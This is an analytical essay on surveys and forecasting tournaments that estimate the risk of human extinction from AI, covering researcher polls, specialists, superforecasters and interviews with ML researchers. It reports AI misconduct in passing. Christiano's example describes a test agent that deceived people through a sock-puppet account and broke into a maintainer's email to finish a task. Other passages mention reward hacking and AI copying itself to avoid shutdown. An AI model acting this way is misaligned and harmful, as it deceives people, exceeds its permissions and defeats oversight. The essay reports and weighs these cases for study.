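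The real answers looked much more like the invented list than like either of these extremes. On the general wording, the standard deviation was 23 points, larger than the mean. "Researchers think there is a 5% chance" implies that researchers agree on the estimate, but only two of the ten invented people answered 5%, and others answered 0% and 80%. It also reduces "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction alone. A fairer summary would be that half of the respondents gave 5% or more and around four in ten gave 10% or more.

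Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the purpose. If you had no idea which researcher to trust and adopted the estimate of one picked at random, your overall chance of catastrophe would be the mean, about 16%. That is a reason to prefer the mean when working out how much to spend on prevention. The median has the advantage that a few careless or extreme answers can't shift it.

Many respondents had mixed expectations. On the broader question, 68.3% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

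### What they thought of the argument's steps

The 2023 survey also covered several steps of the argument that AI could kill everyone, and it found uneven support for them.

The survey asked how likely it was that recursive self-improvement, with AI doing nearly all research, could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% found this likely or quite likely, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% found it unlikely. The medians on this and related questions had hardly changed since 2016.

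To ask about AI's goals, the survey gave respondents a summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the 2014 warning with Hawking. It compares advanced AI to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, since "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, while 14% called it unreal or unimportant. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today. The summary describes the older worry that machines will take instructions too literally, and someone could agree with it without sharing MIRI's worry about training.

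Researchers were least convinced that AI would seek power. They judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. For example, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent put below even odds. Philosophers also dispute this step in the argument that misaligned AI could kill humanity more than any other.

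More than half of respondents also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet in the same survey, a majority gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

In 2023, about 35% of respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% said faster progress would. If the survey that Sandle reports reached similar people, opinion has changed a lot in three years, though the wording of the questions could also explain some of the difference.

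### The critics and Katja Grace's replies

Critics suspect a selection effect because 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would overstate how worried the field is. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such a survey would tend to attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She also objected that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics.

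Grace answers the critics point by point in the FAQ. She argues that few people could have joined to raise the alarm, because the invitation did not mention extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so hardly anyone left in protest when extinction came up.

Mitchell was right that senior people replied less. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but their views were much the same: 59.0% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 57.8% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48.0%, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Women were also less likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less too, and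 because they gave higher estimates of extinction risk, their low response rate reduced the survey's overall estimate.

Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than humans. They can hardly have taken the survey because they feared extinction, yet their median was also 5%. Safety specialists gave a median of 25% in the 2026 survey of safety leaders, but they cannot have produced the 5% result by themselves, because only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

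This is a good defence of the sample, but it makes the 5% figure look less carefully thought out. Some of these people could not remember ever thinking about the subject, so their answers were probably guesses made on the spot. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Grace also accepts that she can't rule out every difference between people who replied and people who didn't. In 2024 she asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

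### Loaded questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to answer them. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to being told to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. That objection is fair for the broader question, which includes the assumption, but the three questions about extinction do not include it. According to Grace, half of the respondents had considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction.

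Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the AI involved could do. Grace concedes that nobody knows how the 5% divides among literal extinction, disempowerment and other disasters. Some respondents wrote in comments that they were thinking of something other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other dangers.

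MIT Sloan describes a study in which AI experts judged 24 risks against a far lower bar than human extinction, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of getting that bad if nobody took extra precautions. The risks overlap, so their probabilities shouldn't be added together, but the study gives some idea of how much more likely experts think a catastrophe is than extinction.

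### Can AI researchers forecast?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, and their survey data include some large inconsistencies. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave even odds by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The format of the question also affected the answers. When researchers gave a year for a fixed probability, they put even odds on the all-tasks milestone 17 years away. When they gave a probability for a fixed year, the estimate was 34 years.

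Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect when they asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some of the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who simply gave a percentage. So people who answer "5%" may just mean "very unlikely".

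Grace doubts that people who answered 5% meant something like one in a million. Someone who meant 0.0001%, and felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Few of the people who wrote 10 or 50 could have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. She adds that researchers who think more about the subject don't usually lower their estimates sharply, as they should if a few examples of rare events were enough to correct them. Her reply makes the one-in-a-million reading unlikely, but it doesn't show that 5% is accurate, and she tells readers to treat the figures as rough.

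Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and he would rather fund research on each danger. His objection is strong if the survey is used to predict whether AI will kill us, but much weaker if it is used to learn what AI researchers believe, because a badly founded belief can still be widely held. Grace makes a similar point when she explains why the survey is worth running. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true, but the survey shows that some researchers are worried.

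### Who paid for it

AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says some people in AI are uncomfortable with this focus and think it comes at the expense of other problems.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has had little reason to please anyone. She adds that biasing the sample for her funders would have defeated the purpose of spending about $100,000 on paying respondents to make it less biased. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She has also written a long article on the arguments against her own side's fears.

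The funding is probably part of the reason anyone asked these questions. It could have changed the answers only through the wording or the choice of people surveyed, and AI Impacts has published both the questions and the anonymised answers. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2016 survey and a version of the 2023 one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues.

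### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries and seemed to find the opposite. The team asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for a probability, and analyzed 3,718 of the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers and sorting them by topic.

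The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, which was not in the top ten. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment. Even if nobody mentioned more than one of these three, only 8.4% had a main worry close to the claim about misaligned AI, about the same share as named misinformation.

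The question records only what came to mind first, so it can't support Karanam's conclusion that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. If extinction were every researcher's second-biggest worry, it might not have appeared in the answers at all. A researcher could consistently write "misinformation" while thinking it almost certain that AI will fill politics with fake videos and putting the chance of extinction at 5%. Similarly, when respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated eleven troubling scenarios, the spread of false information came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, yet a majority of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

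The two results are still in some tension, because a 5% chance that everyone dies is an enormous danger, and someone who took it seriously would probably mention it before fake videos. Perhaps many researchers gave AI Impacts a number that plays little part in how they think about their work. Or perhaps, like most people, they worry more about near and likely harms than about remote but far worse ones. Either way, the London survey shows that extinction is seldom the first worry that comes to AI researchers' minds. This suggests that the issue has low **salience** among them. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues, as distinct from what they believe about it.

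The London survey also has weaknesses. Grace, who has a stake in the comparison, points out that only 4% of the people contacted replied, compared with 15% for her survey, and that outsiders can't check how the team chose its population. A low response rate matters less when the result is this lopsided, but it would be a problem if people who fear extinction had avoided the survey.

The London team also complained that the range of views among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). The AI Impacts data support the claim that views differ widely, but also show that more than a few researchers fear extinction.

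### The same question, put to language models

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put the general wording of the question to 241 AI models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk 2026). Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from none to the maximum. The median estimate was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, and from 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question.

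Kauk doesn't think the models reached the 10% figure independently. They learn from text written by people, which may well include the survey question and its published results, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The developers' later training probably shaped the answers too. The 10% figure falls between the researchers' median and their mean, about where one would expect a rough average of human writing on the subject to be.

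Two results fit this explanation less well. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate, but it raised the upper end of the range the models gave for it. Kauk leaves open the possibility that the more capable models draw partly on some knowledge of what they can do, though he thinks his results don't establish it. Price is a crude measure of capability, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. The newer models' estimates were closer together, perhaps because these models share more of their training data.

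Kauk suggests training models on data without the published estimates to see whether they still give 10%. Until someone does this, we can learn little about the danger from the models' answers that we can't learn from the human surveys. The answers may still influence what people believe. Someone who asks a chatbot how likely AI is to end humanity will probably get an answer near 10% whichever chatbot they use, and Kauk warns that this could give the impression of a consensus that humans have never reached.

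## Safety specialists and forecasters who disagree about extinction

AI safety specialists tend to give much higher probabilities of catastrophe than the median AI researcher, who gives 5%. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, give much lower ones. In 2022 and 2023, members of the two groups spent months trying to change each other's minds, with little success.

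### How worried the specialists are

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. It asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people let it publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's.

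The question did not name a cause, so a respondent could also count a nuclear war, or a dictator who used AI to take power permanently. It also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which is a very different outcome. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped the future, even if no present-day humans were left in it. These people would therefore probably put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone well below 25%.

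They slightly favored spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Their answers averaged −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), compared with +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AI to be able to do nine in ten jobs by 2032 wanted to spend more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later wanted to spend less. The question was about additional money, so someone could think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still want to fund something more neglected.

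In the comments under the results, one reader objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from a single circle, centred on effective altruism and on shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The reader guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of the thinking on the subject. The organisers had also recommended memos by some of its best-known members, which argued for worrying more about human takeovers, and had then presented that view as the one held by the field's leaders. One organiser accepted that the event favoured this circle, but replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

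The objection is a good one about spending, which was the subject of the memos. It matters less for the 25%, because including more people from MIRI would raise the median, while including more academic machine-learning researchers would probably lower it. A bigger selection effect is that people who doubt that AI endangers humanity rarely become leaders in efforts to reduce the danger. The survey therefore measures the level of concern among people already worried about AI, not the views of well-informed people in general.

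### The same field, asked differently

Earlier surveys of specialists gave quite different results:

| Survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference in Oxford, 2008 | superintelligent AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 5% | – |
| Rob Bensinger, 2021 | the future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what their users intended | 30% | 40% |
| Another team, 2021 | existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
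| Summit, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The rise from 5% in 2008 to 25% in 2026 is weak evidence of growing alarm, because the surveys reached different people and the first question was only about extinction, while the last was much broader. The two surveys from 2021 differ from each other by almost as much.

Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent his survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and other organisations that worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The other team wrote to people at several of the same organisations and got 75 answers. Its question covered misuse as well as accidents, so it should have produced higher estimates than Bensinger's, but its median was a third of his.

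The two surveys' results differed partly because of who replied. MIRI's staff gave a median answer of 70% to Bensinger's question, while people from the other organisations gave 26%. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Some respondents may also have given higher answers because they knew that Bensinger was worried. In the other survey, people had to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

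In 2017 Bensinger, who worked in the field, predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently ruin much of the future's value. In his later survey, 11 of the 19 people from those organisations (58%) did. He published the failed prediction along with the results.

### Who they are

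In late 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed several specialists for *MIT Technology Review*. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the post he wrote about the article for his newsletter, Obsolete, describes them as a "small but influential community" of researchers, scientists and policy experts. They include two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, who spent the last part of his career at Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal. Lovely also spoke to Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley; Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now forecasts the course of AI.

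Others work for AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Some of them came to this view late. Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became smarter than people. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to control it.

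They also disagree about how much time is left and whether today's models are already misaligned. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has put the existential risk from AI over the next century at about 10%, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038. He can't rule out its arrival in the next nine months, and he wants governments both to prepare for an early arrival and to work on institutions and treaties that may take many years to build. At the 2026 summit, some attendees thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought today's models were already misaligned in a way that would be deadly if they were more capable.

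### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano is far more alarmed than Ord about the next year. He led alignment research at OpenAI, then ran safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He used to be one of the more moderate specialists. The estimate he published in 2021 was well below the results of Bensinger's survey, though it covered only one way alignment could fail.

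When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless it found much stronger alignment methods, and he thought most people could then die, according to *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Two months later, he told an audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", according to Gibbs's *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026).

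Christiano gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that AI systems were improving very fast. Constantin records that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results they had produced in about a month. They were also getting better at AI research itself, which could set off an intelligence explosion. The second was that theorists had long suspected that training models by reward might teach them to seek power and hide evidence of what they had done, and he thought recent incidents had shown this was more than a theory.

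His example in Toronto came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on a public site to complete a task, and a human who maintained the software got in its way. As Field retells the story, the agent created a second account that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and it also broke into the maintainer's email. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. The incident gives only weak support to the claim that AI will seek power, the part of the argument that AI researchers and philosophers doubt most, because cheating to finish a task is very different from trying to take over the world.

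Christiano has called for the labs to stop improving their algorithms because he worries that the work could be stolen. He said that intruders with very little skill had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and could have taken most of their work on algorithms. If a lab later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He thought that better security might take six to twelve months, and admitted that few people share his view. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that he hopes the AIs will find the solution themselves.

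His figures were easy to misreport. He put the risk of a takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", so the "10%" was a rough order of magnitude. In Toronto he also gave a figure of perhaps 20% for the same year, but that included cases where people were alive and free but could no longer live normally because of collateral damage. He compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip on the condition that developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept that condition. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, dropped it in his opening sentence and told readers that a coin toss might be the best odds we get over the next year or so.

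Wilkins also asked why people who believe this don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". But a seat on the board's safety committee is one of the few positions from which someone might slow a lab down, and Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. So his job doesn't show that he is insincere, though other readers will also have judged the warning by where he works.

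### A tournament to settle the matter

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get specialists and good forecasters to debate the risk of extinction. One of its founders, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had earlier run the forecasting tournaments that first identified superforecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why this method doesn't suit questions about extinction. Forecasters improve by finding out how accurate they were, but a forecast about 2100 won't be scored for decades, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

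The Institute's answer was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts covered several dangers, and 32 of them specialised in AI. The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
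3. The organisers mixed the two groups.
4. Each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts.

The organisers could later reward accuracy on questions about the next few years. For questions about the distant future, they used other incentives, such as rewarding participants for predicting other participants' answers and for giving good explanations.

The AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also reports these figures. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven participants who answered zero. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was still about five times their estimate for nuclear war.

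Four months of discussion barely narrowed the disagreement. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". In the later journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views.

Some participants later blamed the format. The two groups had been working for months by the time they met, and many people were tired. They argued mostly in written comments, and one participant kept wishing for a call instead. Another suspected that working in separate teams had made each side stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

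The experts were also an unrepresentative sample of their fields. The Institute recruited them through blogs, Twitter and organisations that work on existential risk, among other routes, and 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI experts who spend months on a tournament about existential risk probably take the idea more seriously than most. Yet they put the chance of extinction from AI at only 3%, far below the specialists' answers in 2021 and 2026, perhaps because the tournament question covered extinction alone.

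### Looking for the questions that divide them

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with a much smaller group, this time on AI alone. It chose 11 who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, before and after:

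| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many of those who did change their estimates said that the other side's arguments were not the reason.

The participants' main task was to find **cruxes**, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. Such questions are hard to find. Suppose, for example, that a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and they consider whether tests will find some dangerous ability in AI by 2030.

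- The worried person is 90% sure that they will. She would go up to 21% if they do and down to 11% if they don't.
- The sceptic thinks it only 20% likely. He would go up to 0.3% if they do and down to 0.05% if they don't.

An onlooker who splits the difference thinks it 55% likely that the tests will find the ability. For the onlooker, the expected gap between the two in 2030 is

0.55 × (21 − 0.3) + 0.45 × (11 − 0.05) ≈ 16.3 points

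The gap today is 19.9 points, so answering the question should close about 18% of it. If both sides had thought the discovery equally likely, the expected gap would have stayed at 19.9, because a person who reasons consistently can't expect new evidence to move her view in a particular direction. A question can therefore be a crux only if the two sides expect different things to happen soon.

The safety specialists and forecasters looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement about extinction. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between their forecasts, or 5%. Questions about AI's economic effects and its progress on most abilities, which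 people often argue about, were even weaker cruxes.

The two groups also differed on what evidence mattered most. The worried group cared most about whether alignment research would succeed. The sceptics were looking for new lethal technologies, or AI systems that sought power and did harm in the real world. They found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said demonstrations would shift their views. Incidents like the one Christiano described in Toronto look like mild versions of such demonstrations, and it would be useful to ask the same 11 people again.

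The two groups agreed on more than one might expect. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

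This disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity was unlikely to disappear within a lifetime. The worried group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans got there. Neither starting point is silly, and it isn't clear what evidence before 2030 could show which one fits AI.

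### What the failure to agree shows

The sceptics remained unconvinced after spending far more time on the argument than almost any member of the public ever will, and the Institute judged that each side could summarise the other's case well. But one reader of the full study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out the first point in that group's own summary, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

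Eight weeks of discussion with experts raised the median sceptic's estimate by 0.02 percentage points, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade people with better explanations. But the Institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had presumably heard the argument before and rejected it. People new to the subject might be much easier to persuade.

Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because past events always support the sceptic. A third reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that one that can't persuade a group of clever people with good track records isn't strong enough to be an exception. He added that the worried side had more reason to be biased, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right,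 while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

The harsher reader has a point about the high estimates, since it is hard to see how an argument that leaves well-informed people at 0.12% could justify 90%. But his reasoning applies to the sceptics too, who failed over the same weeks to bring the worried group below 20%. He also assumes that the superforecasters' record on other subjects carries over to AI, which we can now partly check.

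### The superforecasters' record on AI

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the superforecasters did badly on the ones about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
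| AI's score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters kept underestimating AI after ChatGPT. Since June 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for new forecasts every month. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many of these forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

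Experts were also too cautious, and so was Todd, who sits on the panel. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are examples, and OpenAI announced a solution to one of those in September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

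At first sight this should hardly affect the superforecasters' estimates of extinction. The sceptics in the follow-up study already thought it 90% likely that very capable AI would arrive by 2100. If it were certain, and nothing else changed, their 0.12% would rise only to

0.12% ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.13%

But their estimates were low partly because they expected several centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that runs the world. They spread the danger fairly evenly over a thousand years, so only a small part of it fell before 2100. If AI is developing much faster than they thought, such a long delay is less plausible, and more of the danger falls in this century. They also relied on the general rule that the world changes slowly, which has just proved wrong about AI.

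This weakens their estimates but doesn't refute them, because they had other reasons to think extinction unlikely. They doubted that AI systems would often develop deadly goals, thought killing everyone would remain difficult, and expected society to respond to the danger. High scores in mathematics are weak evidence about any of these. The slow-change rule has also held up in one respect. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

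The results also don't show that the experts were better forecasters in general. They expected more change than the superforecasters on other subjects too, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. For example, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and simply predicting no change was more accurate than the typical member of either group. That approach does well on most questions but would be useless for predicting an extinction, which could happen only once.

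The Institute found no correlation between how accurate participants' short-term forecasts were and how much they worried about AI in the long term. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term fears to trust.

The newer panel's first three rounds of questions did not ask about extinction, although staff said later rounds would cover risks. Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed in those rounds about how AI would develop, though the experts expected somewhat more progress. This fits the earlier finding that their main disagreement is not about the near future. The Institute first reported, in a widely repeated result, that experts gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after readers complained, because it had actually asked experts what share of the panel would choose that description of the world in 2030.

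Most of the tournament's remaining short-term questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

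## Explaining the claim to machine-learning researchers

The sceptical forecasters rejected the argument even after studying it for weeks. Many machine-learning researchers, who build the systems it is about, had never heard anyone explain it. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, explained it to 97 of them individually.

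Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. The invitation offered payment and asked for views on the benefits and risks of AI, without mentioning AI safety. Few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

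### Where the conversations got stuck

Gates began with what excited and worried people about AI, then asked about the world in fifty years' time, which most had never thought about. As Gates (2022) explained in a talk, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, three main questions followed, each building on the one before:

1. When, if ever, will we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI with the mental abilities to do a job like chief executive?
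2. Will highly intelligent systems fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and is that dangerous?
3. Will they have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and is that dangerous?

The third question is instrumental convergence without the name. Gates argued back when people objected, and some conversations never got that far.

Three quarters of the researchers expected AGI eventually. Some of the others couldn't see how current progress would lead to it, or thought it would take an entirely new method. A few believed that human biology or creativity was special. Gates replied that evolution had produced human intelligence, and that people are in many ways better engineers than evolution. Systems built on deep learning have since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which weakens the doubts about current methods.

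Many accepted the second argument because they had seen the problem in their own field. Gates gave the example of a boat in a racing game, which its designers had rewarded for scoring points. Instead of racing, it circled in a corner where it could collect points. Most people who disagreed expected engineers to fix such problems as part of their normal work or catch them in testing. Others pointed out that humans don't share one another's goals either. Gates answered that most humans have little power and at least share a common biology.

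On the third question, people said that nobody would design a system's rewards that way, that humans could physically stop the system, or that another AI could watch it. One suggestion was not to tell the AI it could be shut down. Gates thought a capable system would work that out and might copy itself to the internet before anyone could shut it down. Gates had more sympathy for those who said it was too early to predict how future systems would fail. Someone worrying about AI in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning.

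Gates said in the talk, which covered the first 86 interviews, that researchers were much less willing to accept the third argument than the second. The final count doesn't support this. Of the 95 people who answered the second question, 55 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation, as did 55 of the 91 who answered the third. On the second question, 58 people rejected the argument at some point, so at least 18 (55 + 58 − 95) both accepted and rejected it within the hour.

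Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. But Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, and people who had rejected the second argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had accepted it. There was also no comparison group, and some may have answered favorably because they liked the interviewer. None of those who had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research reported doing anything new.

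### What they liked to read

Gates and Collin Burns then tried written and recorded introductions. They gave the same eight to 28 researchers, randomly chosen from authors at three leading conferences, who rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* gives the overall order, in which second and third place were close to a tie, as were fourth and fifth:

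1. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on why larger AI systems behave in new ways
2. Gates's own talk about the interviews
3. Sam Bowman, who works on language models, on why his colleagues should engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, on common arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's short essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*
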